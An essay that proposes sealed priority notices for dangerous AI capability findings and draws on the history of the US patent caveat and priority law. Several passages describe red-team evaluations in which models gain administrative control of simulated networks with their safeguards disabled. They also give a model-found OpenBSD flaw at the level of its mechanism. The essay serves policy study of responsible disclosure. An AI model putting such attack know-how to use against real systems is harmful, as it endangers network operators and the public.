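# Sealed priority notices for dangerous AI capability findings, and the patent caveat as a model

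## What a sealed notice would do for a developer

A sealed notice is a dated record that a party holds a result, filed without making the result public. It is meant to secure priority, which is recognition, in law or among scientists, as the first to reach a result. Between 1836 and 1910, the US Patent Office accepted a similar document called a caveat, a secret notice of an unfinished invention. AI companies might now need something similar for dangerous capability findings. Such a finding is evidence that an AI system can do, or has produced, something that could cause serious harm in the wrong hands, such as breaking into the network that runs a power station. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a finding secret, but may still want to show later that it had the result on a certain date.

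Scientists normally establish priority by publishing. Publication dates the claim, lets other people check it by describing the method, and spreads the knowledge so that anyone can build on it. In the 1940s the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about checking and sharing as norms of science, under the names organised scepticism and communalism. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) takes them as its starting point in drafting a code for AI safety research. Scientists usually have no reason to separate dating, checking and sharing, but when the result is a working method of attack, the people who build on it may include criminals. A sealed notice is an attempt to date the claim without spreading the knowledge.

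A sealed notice does not, on its own, establish that a finding is correct. In *Re: Establishing Priority for Patents* (2001), an email exchange, J. Adrian Pickering recommended filing only the hash of a research paper, a short code computed from the text that conceals it and can later be used to show that nobody has changed it. A correspondent jokingly replied with a line of gibberish, presented it as the hash of a short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and offered to reveal the proof in return for a grant. The joke is fair, because the date on a hidden document is evidence of when somebody wrote it, not of whether it is right.

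Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that the most consequential claims in AI safety research are often the least reproducible, because companies withhold the prompts, scoring rules and test software behind them. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to sort such claims by how much outsiders can see. A confidential panel would examine material that is too dangerous to publish. If even a panel cannot see the material, a paper could include the claim as context but could not use it to support a conclusion about whether a model is safe to release. By that standard, a sealed notice whose contents nobody has examined would count for very little as scientific evidence, however useful it might be for establishing a date.

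### How developers test for dangerous capabilities

The basic method is to give a model a harmful task in a place where it can do no harm, and count how often it succeeds. In computer security, that place is often a cyber range, a simulated network that testers build for the model to attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, reports on the hardest range AISI has used so far. Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), each model began on a machine connected to the network, with no login credentials. AISI gave it one goal, to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows systems, and no further help.

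The two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

A perfect score like that means little without the test's set-up. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network had automated protection but no security staff responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines inside the network, which gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. A critic therefore needs to see the set-up more than anything else, but it is also the part a developer is most likely to withhold, because it can include the attack tools and the route that worked.

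Some tests measure only whether a model can plan an attack. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that the security company Frenos asked ten models to plan attacks on industrial systems, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and three of them built a complete plan in roughly 90% of attempts. Frenos published the success rates but withheld the models' names. Other tests measure how far a model can carry an attack. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern about its model Claude Mythos Preview was that it could turn software flaws into building blocks for an attack and then join those into a complete one.

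Outside evaluators run such tests too, but they often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026).

### Reasons to want a dated record

The obvious benefit is credit. Researchers who keep a result secret give up publication, the usual way to show that they had it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley accepted that loss in 2018, when it became the first prominent AI research group to stop openly publishing all of its findings, as Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported.

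A developer might also want proof of good conduct. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. An auditor may well ask when a company learned that its model could attack industrial systems, and what the company did next. A notice dated by an outsider would be more convincing evidence of when the company learned this than its own files. But the notice would also document the company's negligence if it filed on 1 March and released the model unprotected in April.

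A developer that says nothing about a finding for months also risks a competitor announcing the same result as new. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to a selected group of organisations in April 2026, Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous capabilities, expected other companies to release comparable models in six to 18 months. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* reported that estimate, and also that OpenAI was already finishing a similar model. Anthropic avoided the risk by announcing the capability at once and holding back most of the details. Graham's reason was that the security industry needed to know what might be coming, which it could not have learned from a sealed notice.

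### Four kinds of finding

How much a notice is worth, and how long the secret needs to last, depends on what the developer has found.

A specific software flaw is a mistake in one program, and fixing it largely ends the danger. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The code that tracks missing pieces of an internet transmission checked the end of a range of data but not the start. An attacker could supply a start so far out of range that the arithmetic overflowed, which made two contradictory conditions both true and crashed the machine. The thousand runs that found this flaw and several dozen others cost under $20,000. Anthropic could explain the OpenBSD flaw in full because it already had a fix. More than 99% of the flaws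 the model had found had no fix, and for some of those Anthropic published only hashes.

A general method of attack works against many targets, and each target needs its own repair. One example is a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that a researcher who finds a jailbreak for weapons-related information has no safe way to report it outside the companies' bounty programmes. The quantum circuits for breaking encryption that Google withheld in 2026 are another example of a general method.

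A test score is different again, because it describes one version of one model. In April 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a range that imitates an industrial site, and had got stuck in the office-computing part of the network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that some weeks later a newer version of the model, under the same name, solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A score contains no flaw to repair, and an attacker learns little from the bare number except that the task can be done.

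The danger of a training technique that makes models more capable is what other developers would build with it. The AI company Conjecture wrote an internal policy for keeping such insights secret when they would speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and noted that safety research can produce them. But the holder also profits from the secrecy, so outsiders can't tell whether a company is guarding a technique for everyone's safety or as a trade secret. A sealed notice would suit either purpose.

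### Developers A and B

Suppose that on 1 March Developer A tests whether its newest model can take over a simulated industrial network, and the model succeeds in 14 of 20 trials. A tells nobody. On 1 June Developer B finds that its own model can do the same. A wants credit for being first, but it does not want to publish the network's design, the tools it gave the model, or the logs of the successful attacks.

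The case is invented, but AISI's 3 in 10 on Cooling Tower is a real result of the same sort. With only 20 trials, 14 successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 48% to 85%, at 95% confidence. If B's model had succeeded 12 or 16 times, nobody could say confidently which model was stronger. The definition of "the same finding" therefore has to allow for some difference in success rates.

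On 1 March A could publish everything, which would establish the date of its finding but also make the set-up available to anyone. It could instead announce only the score. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, an essay that favours more sharing, mentions a precedent, an evaluation of GPT-4 and Claude that came out without transcripts or details of the AI agents involved. Announcing the score would date the claim, but B and everyone else would learn that a current model can take over an industrial network, and A could later describe the set-up in whatever way looked best.

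Or A could file a sealed notice and stay silent until B announces. To be useful in June, the notice would have to record the details needed to interpret the score: the exact version of the model, the network, whether the safeguards were on, how much computing the model could use, and every trial A ran, so that A could not pick its best 20 out of 200. When B announces, A can point to the filing date. But to prove what the file contains, A must let somebody see the material it wanted to keep secret.

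### Whether such a register exists

No register of sealed priority notices for AI findings in general appears to exist as of December 2026, nor does a worked-out proposal for one. The nearest formal proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), describes a warning system. The US Congress would appoint a coordinator inside the government, and AI developers and independent researchers would report evidence of dangerous capabilities to the coordinator in confidence. The law would require some of them to report. The coordinator would pass the important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies responsible for particular threats, to give them as much time as possible to prepare before the public heard. The model is coordinated disclosure in software security, in which the finder of a flaw tells those who can fix it, then tells the public after an agreed delay.

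Under this scheme, A would report its result in March, and the people who protect industrial networks could start work three months before B's test. The report would not give A priority over B, because the scheme is meant to warn defenders. A sealed notice would establish A's date but give defenders no warning.

The Federation of American Scientists published a short policy version, which says a company might not alert the authorities because it fears for its trade secrets or fears that a regulator will hold the report against it. A sealed notice would ease both fears because the government would have nothing to read, but for the same reason it could not warn the government of a danger. The Commerce Department collected mandatory reports on dangerous capabilities for a time under a 2023 presidential order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

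Other schemes deal with who may see a result. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sets out how widely companies should share the results of biological tests. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for ruling on hazardous results. Vishwarupe and colleagues' confidential panel is another such scheme. All of these would help with checking, but none offers a way to decide between A and B.

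The remaining option is informal. People who believe their ideas are too hazardous to publish have suggested posting hashes of them online and claiming credit later. Anyone can do this today for free, but nobody compares the entries, and someone who posts ten hashes doesn't have to reveal the nine ideas that turned out wrong.

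## The United States patent caveat, 1836 to 1910

Congress created the caveat in section 12 of the Patent Act of 1836, the same law that set up the US Patent Office and required it to examine applications before granting patents. For 74 years, the Office stored inventors' secret notices, compared later patent applications with them, and wrote to a notice's owner when it found an overlap, a service nobody provides for people who post hashes.

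### How section 12 worked

The caveat was for an inventor who wanted "further time to mature" a new process, machine or improvement. To file one, the inventor had to be a US citizen or a foreigner who had lived in the country for the previous year and had sworn that they intended to become a citizen. A foreigner living abroad could apply for a patent, for at least ten times a citizen's fee, but could not file a caveat.

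A caveat had to set out the invention's design, purpose and main distinguishing features, and ask for protection until the inventor had finished. A patent applicant, by contrast, had to describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to build it, identify exactly which part was new, supply drawings and usually a model, and swear to being the first inventor. Section 12 did not require an oath for a caveat, but in July 1853 Charles Mason, the Commissioner of Patents, ordered the Office to refuse any caveat without a sworn statement of citizenship and originality. *Scientific American* printed the order as *Oaths Required for Caveats* and expected honest inventors to approve. The oath was the only safeguard of originality, since the Office did not examine caveats for novelty.

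The caveat fee in 1836 was $20, which the Office counted towards the $30 patent fee if the inventor later obtained a patent. In 1861 Congress cut the caveat fee to $10 and charged $15 for a patent application and $20 for the grant, according to the Edison Papers, a scholarly edition of Thomas Edison's records at Rutgers University. When Congress restated the caveat provision in the Patent Act of 1870, it left out the credit towards the patent. An inventor who filed one caveat and then obtained a patent therefore paid $45, compared with $35 for someone who obtained a patent without filing a caveat.

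The Office kept the caveat in its "confidential archives", and it stayed in force for one year. Section 12 did not mention renewal, but in practice inventors could renew each year by paying again. While the caveat was in force, the Commissioner had to watch for other people's patent applications that might overlap with it. Only an application triggered a warning, so two inventors could each have a caveat for the same machine in the archive and hear nothing until one of them applied. Under that rule, Developers A and B would not have learned about each other if both had filed only sealed notices.

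When a rival applied, the Commissioner put the rival's application in the confidential archives as well and wrote to the owner of the caveat. Section 12 entitled the owner to know that the application existed but did not provide for the owner to see it. The owner then had three months to file a complete application. Under the 1836 Act, the three months ran from the day the letter arrived, a date the Office could not easily check. The 1870 Act counted from the day the Office posted the letter in Washington and added the usual delivery time.

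If the Commissioner thought the two applications claimed the same thing, the Office held an interference, a proceeding to decide which claimant had invented first. By Edison's time this resembled a trial. Each side could bring testimony and exhibits before a specialist examiner, and the loser could appeal to the Commissioner and then to a federal court in the District of Columbia. Afterward, anyone with an interest could still challenge the patent in an ordinary lawsuit.

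Under section 8 of the 1836 Act, inventors who had already written a full description could instead pay the patent fee and have the Office keep the description in its secret archives for up to a year while they built the model. They too were entitled to notice of interfering applications.

### Whether a caveat secured priority

Section 12 promised inventors who filed a caveat a warning and three months in which to apply. It did not promise priority, though histories often describe the caveat as a way of securing it, and the Edison Papers say that inventors filed caveats to establish it. The Office or a court decided afterwards who had been first, and a dispute over brass kettles shows how little the order of filing could matter.

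Lyman Camp and Orlando Minard had each invented substantially the same machine for making the kettles.

| | Camp | Minard |
|---|---|---|
| Had the idea, according to the evidence | 1848 | 1847 |
| Completed a working machine | January 1854 | October 1854 |
| Filed a caveat | 16 January 1854 | 17 April 1854 |
| Received a patent | January 1855 | April 1856 |

When Camp applied for a patent in November 1854, the Office should have written to Minard but forgot. The owners of Camp's patent later sued a Connecticut company that was relying on Minard's patent. The case, *Phelps et al. v. Brown et al.*, reached the federal circuit court in Connecticut. Camp had the earlier caveat, machine and patent, but according to the evidence, Minard had the idea first.

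The trial judge told the jury to find for Minard's side if Minard had been the first to discover the invention and was working on it with reasonable diligence when Camp received the patent. The jury found for Minard's side, and in September 1859 the court refused to order a new trial. Justice Nelson explained that the caveat existed to protect a discoverer from the rule that otherwise favoured whoever first put an invention to practical use. He also held that Minard should not suffer for the missing letter, an oversight he called "not surprising" given how many applications the Commissioner had to deal with.

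A caveat, then, could help secure priority. Nelson treated Minard's caveat as part of the reason the law protected Minard, but it helped only because a jury believed that Minard had made his discovery first and had kept working on it. Camp's caveat was three months older but did not save his patent. The warning system also failed, and for more than three years two sets of owners held patents on substantially the same machine.

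A caveat could also serve as evidence of a date, although the courts read it narrowly. In *Ex parte Woodruff and Cobb*, which the circuit court of the District of Columbia decided in January 1860, T. T. Woodruff and Zenos Cobb both claimed a railway seat that converted into a couch. The Commissioner had ruled for Cobb, who relied on the date of his application, 8 June 1858. Woodruff had two witnesses and a caveat from February 1857, renewed in 1858. But the caveat described a slightly different seat, which he had since patented in the same words.

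Judge Merrick refused to extend the caveat to the second seat. A caveat that described one arrangement of parts in detail did not alert the Office to any other, and Merrick did not think one caveat could directly protect several inventions. He still ruled for Woodruff, because witnesses convinced him that Woodruff had worked out the disputed seat by December 1856. Their testimony alone might have looked suspicious, but the caveat and two earlier patents showed that Woodruff was already working in that field and was unlikely to be stealing other people's ideas.

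By Merrick's reasoning, a sealed notice from Developer A describing one model's attack on one simulated network would directly protect that result and little else. The notice would still make A's staff more believable if they later gave evidence about a closely related test. Merrick left open whether a caveat written in general terms should be read more broadly, so inventors had some reason to be vague.

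Filing a caveat was optional throughout this period. Section 12 provided only that an inventor "may" file one. In *Heath v. Hildreth*, an 1841 appeal, a lawyer nevertheless argued that Heath had no right to a patent, partly because he had never filed a caveat.

### Gray's telephone caveat

The best-known caveat is Elisha Gray's, which reached the Patent Office on 14 February 1876, the same day as Alexander Graham Bell's application for a telephone patent. Gray wrote in *Exhibit 2*, the copy of the caveat later used as evidence, that his object was "to transmit the tones of the human voice through a telegraphic circuit". The speaker's voice would shake a diaphragm, which would change the electrical resistance of a liquid and so vary the current. At the other end, the varying current would pass through an electromagnet, which would move a second diaphragm and reproduce the sound.

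According to Hounshell's *Two Paths to the Telephone* (1980), Gray sketched this device on 11 February, about two months after thinking of it. Bell sketched a similar one on 9 March, 24 days after applying for his patent. Gray's caveat was therefore what Congress had intended, a prompt record of an idea he had not yet built.

On 19 February, five days after the filings, the examiner, Zenas Wilber, noticed that Bell's application and Gray's caveat both covered variable resistance. He suspended Bell's application for 90 days to give Gray time to file a full application, according to the encyclopedia article *Elisha Gray*.

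Bell then came to Washington and visited Wilber. According to the Telephone Museum's *On this day in Telephone History February 29TH 1876*, Wilber told Bell that Gray's caveat showed a liquid transmitter, and asked for proof that Bell had thought of the idea himself. Bell pointed to an application he had filed a year earlier, which used mercury in a circuit breaker, and Wilber accepted this as proof. On 29 February Bell's lawyer filed an amendment to distinguish the telephone application from the caveat. Wilber had suspended that application for 90 days, but the Office granted the patent on 7 March, 17 days after the suspension began.

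If that account is right, Wilber revealed the most important part of a secret document to the person it was supposed to be secret from. Saying nothing would have been hard, because he could not ask Bell to explain an overlap without revealing something about what overlapped. The leak does not prove that Bell took the idea from Gray, as the encyclopedia article cites Library of Congress documents indicating that Bell had used liquid transmitters in other experiments for three years.

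People still dispute whether Bell's application or Gray's caveat arrived first that day. In the usual account, Bell's lawyers were a few hours ahead. Hearing Health Matters' *The Graying of Bell's Telephone Patent* calls this a myth that Bell's side encouraged, and argues that the Office would have recorded Gray's caveat first if it had not given Bell's application special treatment. The order of arrival doesn't prove who invented the telephone, but it may have mattered for the warning, because the 1870 Act covered applications that a rival made within the year after the caveat. If Bell's application arrived first, Gray was arguably not entitled to a warning.

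Gray could have forced a decision by applying for a patent himself. The Office invited him to do so, according to Powering the New Era's *Elisha Gray*, and he asked his patent attorney and his main backer, the Western Union Telegraph Company, for advice. He did not apply in time. Nobody doubted the date on his caveat, but a later ruling held that he had lost the right to have his invention considered, because he had done nothing that amounted to completing it until others had shown that it was useful. The Supreme Court upheld Bell's priority in 1888, according to an older encyclopedia entry also titled *Elisha Gray*.

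### Meucci's lapsed caveat

Antonio Meucci, an Italian inventor living on Staten Island, had filed a caveat for a "Sound Telegraph" more than four years before Gray. According to Acoustics Today (2007), he filed on 28 December 1871, paying $10 to the Office and $10 to a lawyer, and renewed the caveat until 28 December 1874. A full patent would have cost $250, including drawings and the attorney's fee, and his partners would not pay for it. Two more renewals, at $10 each, would have kept the caveat in force on the day Bell applied.

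A friend, Angelo Bertolino, swore in 1885 that Meucci had been too poor to renew the caveat. In an affidavit reproduced in Chez Basilio's *Testimonies on the poverty of Antonio Meucci from 1870 onwards*, Bertolino said that he had paid for the last renewal himself, and that when he reminded Meucci that the next one was due in 1874, Meucci told him he could not raise the money. Bertolino dated Meucci's poverty from 1871, when Meucci was badly hurt in a ferry explosion. The article *Antonio Meucci* questions this explanation, because Meucci received patents for other inventions in 1872, 1873, 1875 and 1876. Somebody else may have paid for those patents, but they make it harder to attribute the lapse entirely to a lack of $10.

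It is also doubtful that renewing the caveat for $10 would have won Meucci the telephone patent. If the caveat had still been in force, the Office would have had to compare it with Bell's application and write to Meucci if it found an overlap, which might have got him a hearing. The caveat could still serve as evidence after his right to a warning expired in 1874, but a federal court later held, in a lawsuit over Bell's patent, that it contained no elements of an electric speaking telephone that would give Meucci priority.

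### Edison's bundles

The Edison Papers list 57 caveats by Thomas Edison from 1872 to 1891, including six from one day in January 1875. Those six all concerned sending two or four messages at once over one telegraph wire. Another, on acoustic telegraphs, is dated a month before Bell's application and Gray's caveat. A caveat could cover several inventions if they concerned the same subject.

In March 1889 Edison began to put several subjects in one caveat. The first of these covered phonographs, ore separation, electric lighting and the Kinetoscope, an early machine for watching films. By August 1890 he had filed four more, which included a typewriter, a battery and an electric railway. Edison was using caveats as a general record of his laboratory's work, which is close to what an AI developer might want from a sealed notice. The Patent Office objected, and he went back to single subjects.

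The objection made practical sense because an examiner with an application for an electric railway would have had little reason to look in a caveat filed under phonographs. Bundling therefore made the warning less likely to work, but it also let Edison date several unrelated inventions for one $10 fee. Merrick had already doubted, in Woodruff's case, that one caveat could protect more than one invention. But weaker protection hardly mattered to someone who mainly wanted a dated record. Similarly, an AI company that could file its entire test log every week for a small fee could wait for a competitor's announcement and then search its filings for a match.

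### Decline and repeal

The Commissioner of Patents reported the number of caveats to Congress each year. The figures for these years come from a table covering the previous half century in the U.S. Patent Office's *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Patents* for 1889.

| Year | Caveats filed |
|---|---|
| 1840 | 228 |
| 1850 | 602 |
| 1860 | 1,084 |
| 1861 | 700 |
| 1868 | 3,705 |
| 1876 | 2,697 |
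| 1889 | 2,481 |

Caveat filings fell at the start of the Civil War, then grew fivefold by their peak in 1868. Congress had halved the fee in 1861, which may have helped, but inventors were also filing many more patent applications. After 1868 the number of caveats gradually fell while applications kept growing. In 1840 the Office received about 30 caveats per hundred applications. In 1869 it received about 19 per hundred (3,624 caveats and 19,271 applications), according to the *Annual Report of the Commissioner of Patents for 1869*. By 1889 it received only six per hundred.

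In 1889, caveat fees of $10 each made up less than 2% of the Patent Office's receipts, and the Office ran a surplus of almost $229,000. Searching the caveats was more of a burden. In principle, examiners had to check more than 40,000 applications a year against the caveats in force, and the Commissioner complained in that year's report about overcrowding, with nine desks in one room of 19 by 23 feet.

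The best evidence on why inventors lost interest comes from a commission that the government appointed in 1898 to revise the patent laws. Many experienced patent attorneys told the commissioners that they always advised clients not to file caveats. A carefully written caveat cost almost as much to prepare as a patent application. Since the inventor had to file an application later anyway, he paid nearly twice for no practical advantage. The attorneys' advice deserves some weight because they could have charged for preparing caveats too.

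The commissioners' cost estimate differs greatly from Meucci's $20, but both may be right. A caveat could be cheap if it left out most of the detail, though the court's opinion of Meucci's caveat shows the risk of doing that. An inventor who could afford a careful caveat could usually afford to apply for a patent. Those who were not ready to apply could keep dated notebooks and find witnesses, which is roughly how Woodruff won. The caveat was most useful to someone with an unfinished invention and very little money, but that person was the least likely to keep paying for renewals or to have a full application ready within three months of a warning.

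The commissioners also had a legal objection. They thought that if Americans could file caveats, foreigners would have to be allowed to as well. In their view, a caveat did practically nothing except establish that its author had conceived the invention by the filing date. A foreigner's caveat would therefore bring in evidence of acts abroad, which the Office and the courts had always refused as proof of when someone had made an invention. It would then be hard to refuse evidence that the foreigner had later built the machine abroad. The commissioners recommended repeal.

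Congress did the opposite at first. In the Patent Act of 1903 it replaced "citizen" with "person" in the caveat provision, which opened the system to foreigners. Seven years later it abolished the caveat in *An Act To repeal section forty-nine hundred and two* (1910). Congress gave no reasons in the act, but the commission's complaints and the falling number of caveats probably explain most of the decision. Even Edison had almost stopped filing them by then. The editors of his papers have found only two after 1891, from 1896 and 1907. The repeal took effect on 1 July 1910 and did not affect caveats already filed, so one filed on the last day of June could still produce a warning until the summer of 1911.

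### Two successors

The Patent Office later offered two other ways to date an invention before applying for a full patent.

| | Caveat | Disclosure document | Provisional application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 1836–1910 | 1969–2007 | Since 1995 |
| Term | One year, renewable | Two years | 12 months, not renewable |
| Warning if a rival applies | Yes | No | No |
| Use of the date | Evidence in a dispute | Evidence in a dispute | Filing date for a later application |

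The Disclosure Document Program began in 1969 as an alternative to a popular practice in which inventors posted themselves a description of their invention and kept the envelope sealed. The postmark was weak evidence, since anyone can post an unsealed envelope and fill it later. For $10, the Office stamped the description with a date and kept it for two years, then destroyed it unless the inventor had referred to it in a patent application. The Office did not examine the document or compare it with anyone else's. It ended the programme in February 2007, on the grounds that few inventors got real benefit from it and that a provisional application protected them better.

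A provisional application is a patent application without formal claims, which the Office does not examine. If the inventor files a full application within 12 months, it can take the provisional's date for anything the provisional described properly. This is more useful than evidence of a date, especially since 2013, when the United States replaced its first-to-invent rule with one that generally favours the first inventor to file. An inventor who misses the deadline can usually file another provisional, but it will have a new date, whereas renewing his caveat let Meucci keep his original date.

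The provisional application's disclosure requirement is a more serious drawback for a dangerous AI finding than its short term. Like the full application of 1836, a provisional must explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. The Office keeps the provisional secret at first, but opens the file to the public once the inventor relies on its date in a published application or a patent. Developer A therefore could not use a provisional to claim the March date and still keep its attack method secret for long.

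## What it means to be first

Developer A got its result in March and Developer B in June, but A counts as "first" under only some of the four rules used in patent law and science.

First to invent, the American rule until 2013, gives priority to the earliest inventor, even if someone else applied for the patent sooner. First to file gives it to the earliest applicant. First to publish, which is roughly how scientists assign credit, gives it to whoever makes the result public first. First to possess lets someone who was already using an invention keep using it after a rival patents it, but doesn't let them stop others from using it.

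Suppose A files a sealed notice of its result and says nothing, while B publishes on 10 June and applies for a patent on its testing method the same day.

| Rule | Who wins |
|---|---|
| First to invent | A, if it can prove the March date and did not conceal the invention |
| First to file | B, because a sealed notice is not a patent application |
| First to publish | B |
| First to possess | B gets the patent, but A may keep using its own method |

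The American version of first to possess would not help A. It covers only commercial use that began at least a year before the rival's application, and A had a lead of about three months.

Nobody can patent a test result such as 14 successes in 20 trials, so a dispute between A and B would mostly be about reputation. Patent law is still a useful guide, because judges have had to decide, with money at stake, what somebody must have done by a certain date to count as first. They have decided many such cases because rivals often reach the same invention at about the same time. *First to File as a Rule of Evidence* gives the examples of Bell and Gray with the telephone, and Edison and Swan with the light bulb.

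### Conception, diligence and reduction to practice

Congress wrote a three-part first-to-invent test into section 102(g) of the patent statute. USPTO's *2138 Pre-AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(g)* (2024), a chapter of the Patent Office's examiner manual, collects the court decisions on each part.

Conception is the mental part of inventing. The inventor must have a definite idea of the complete, working invention, clear enough that a skilled person could build it without extensive experiments. Hoping for a result is not enough. In *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), the court did not accept that an inventor had conceived his invention when he hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size but had no firm reason to expect it. To prove conception, the inventor also needs some evidence besides his own word.

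Reduction to practice means making the invention work. The inventor had to build a device or carry out a process that included every feature in dispute and did its job, though it didn't have to be good enough to sell. Filing a full patent application also counted, even if the inventor had built nothing.

Normally, whoever first made the invention work had priority. Diligence, meaning reasonably steady work on the invention, mattered only when one inventor had the idea first but finished second. That inventor could still win by showing diligence from just before the rival had the idea until their own version was finished. Minard's side won the brass-kettle case on much the same principle.

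Suppose A's engineers settled on their method in January and B's in April. A had the idea first and made it work first, so its diligence would not matter. If A's model had not succeeded until July, A would have to account for its work from just before April until July. Courts could be strict about this. In one 1983 case, an inventor lost over a period of only two days because he had no evidence of work during those days or the months before. A lack of university funding did not excuse a gap either. In 2016, however, a federal appeals court said the aim was to check that nobody had unreasonably delayed the invention, not to search the records for idle days.

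An inventor also had to realise at the time that the invention had worked. In *Estee Lauder v. L'Oreal* (1997), one side had finished its tests before the crucial date but did not realise until afterwards that they had succeeded, so the court would not give it the earlier date. AI developers could easily have the same problem, because they can run automated tests faster than their staff can read the results. If A's model took over the network on 1 March but nobody read the logs until 15 June, A's date would be 15 June, after B's. A company that sealed its entire test log every week, much as Edison bundled his caveats, could prove that it had the data but not that anyone had understood it.

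### Mason's gun clip

An inventor who met every part of this test could still lose by keeping the finished invention secret. The leading case is *Mason v. Hepburn*, decided by the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia in 1898.

Mason worked for the Winchester Repeating Arms Company. In June 1887 he drew a one-piece clip that closed the end of a gun's magazine and held it to the barrel. The company made the clip in July, fitted it to a new shotgun, and put the gun away in its model room, where only Mason and a few other employees ever saw it. In April 1894 Hepburn, who knew nothing about Mason's clip, applied for a patent on the same device and received it that September. Mason saw the patent in the Patent Office's gazette and applied for his own on 31 December, more than seven years after he had finished the clip.

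Justice Shepard accepted Mason's dates and ruled that the clip was complete in July 1887, although the Patent Office's tribunals had disagreed about whether the evidence proved that the gun was test-fired. He also rejected the idea that the clip had become a "lost art", since it was still attached to the gun and Mason could have picked it up at any time. Without Hepburn's competing claim, Mason could have waited seven years and still received a patent.

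Mason lost anyway. Shepard reasoned that Congress had created patents to benefit the public, and that for seven years the public had gained nothing from Mason's clip, nor had Mason intended it to. Hepburn had worked in good faith when no one else appeared to have made the invention, and had then given it to the public. Shepard held that, between the two, the law should regard Hepburn as "the real inventor".

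The same court applied the rule in 1902, in *Thomson v. Weston*, against an inventor who thought his device was unpatentable and deliberately hid it until someone else had patented it and put it into wide use. But in *Brown v. Blood*, the court called the rule "a strict one" and found too little evidence of concealment to rank the first inventor behind a more diligent rival.

Congress later adopted the principle in section 102(g), under which an earlier inventor could defeat a later one only if the earlier inventor had not "abandoned, suppressed, or concealed" the invention. According to the USPTO manual, concealment could be deliberate, or a court could infer it from a long delay. In 1976, a court considered a four-year delay between finishing an invention and applying for a patent unreasonable on its face. Another court found that a patent attorney's heavy workload did not excuse a long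 delay, although about three months might have been excusable. An inventor who had put the work aside could still win priority by resuming it just before the rival entered the field and then applying promptly. Preparing to sell the invention didn't count as resuming work.

### Whether a sealed notice is concealment

This rule is the main legal difficulty for a sealed notice. Applied to A and B, the argument runs as follows.

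1. A party that finishes an invention and then conceals it loses priority to a later, independent inventor who makes it public.
2. A finished on 1 March, when its model took over the network and its staff saw that it had.
3. A party that takes no steps within a reasonable time to make a finished invention public has concealed it.
4. A took no such steps. It filed a sealed notice in order to keep the details from the public.
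5. B reached the result independently and published it.
6. B therefore has priority, although A was three months earlier.

The old caveat mostly avoided this problem because it covered unfinished inventions, and courts did not apply the concealment rule to an idea nobody had yet made to work. A sealed notice of a dangerous capability, however, usually records a test that has already succeeded.

A would reply that a dated filing is not concealment. The weakest version of this reply is that A, unlike Mason, lodged its record with an outsider who could confirm the date. But Shepard believed Mason's date, so better proof of it would have made no difference. Mason lost because of what he did after July 1887.

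A better version compares the notice with a patent application. The Patent Office traditionally kept applications secret until it granted a patent, but courts treated filing as the opposite of concealment because it was a step towards publication. A sealed notice that A must open by a fixed date is also a step towards publication. If A can renew the notice indefinitely, or let it expire unopened, the comparison fails. An inventor who abandoned a patent application generally lost the benefit of its filing date and could use the application only as evidence of having had the idea.

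A could also point to its motive. Shepard quoted an earlier Supreme Court opinion condemning an inventor who withheld an invention to use it "indefinitely and exclusively for his own profit", and A is withholding an attack method so that criminals can't use it. That is a real difference, but section 102(g) contained no exception for good motives. A would have a stronger case if it had confidentially warned the people who protect industrial networks, since the public would then have got some benefit from the discovery. Even so, a confidential warning is not one of the steps that courts recognised, which were a patent application, a public document and public use.

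A's delay of about three months would probably not have led a court to infer concealment. But A's concealment was deliberate, so B would not need to rely on the delay. The reply seems strong for a notice that opens on a fixed and fairly early date, but weak for one that its owner can keep closed for years.

### What changed in March 2013

This argument no longer matters for new American patents. An application whose claims all date from 16 March 2013 or later falls under the first-inventor-to-file rule, so A's earlier work would not defeat B's application, whether or not A concealed it. B must still have made the invention itself rather than copied it from A.

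An earlier publication can defeat B. Under the provisions explained in USPTO's *2152 Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)* (2013), inventors who publish have a year to apply for a patent, and their publication generally blocks anyone who applies after it. If A had published on 1 March, it could have blocked B's June application and still obtained a patent itself. The new rule therefore partly rewards being first to publish, which makes it even less favourable to a sealed notice.

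The change mattered less than one might expect, because the earliest inventor is often also the earliest applicant. In *Are the U.S. Patent Priority Rules Really Necessary?*, Lemley and Chien (2003) studied priority disputes in the Patent Office and the courts. The first to file was usually the first to invent, but in more than 40% of the cases the first inventor had filed last. The share among all patents must be far lower, since a later applicant has little reason to start an expensive dispute without some evidence of having invented first. Supporters of the old rule had argued that it protected small inventors, who could not always afford to file quickly. Lemley and Chien found mixed evidence but no clear advantage for small inventors.

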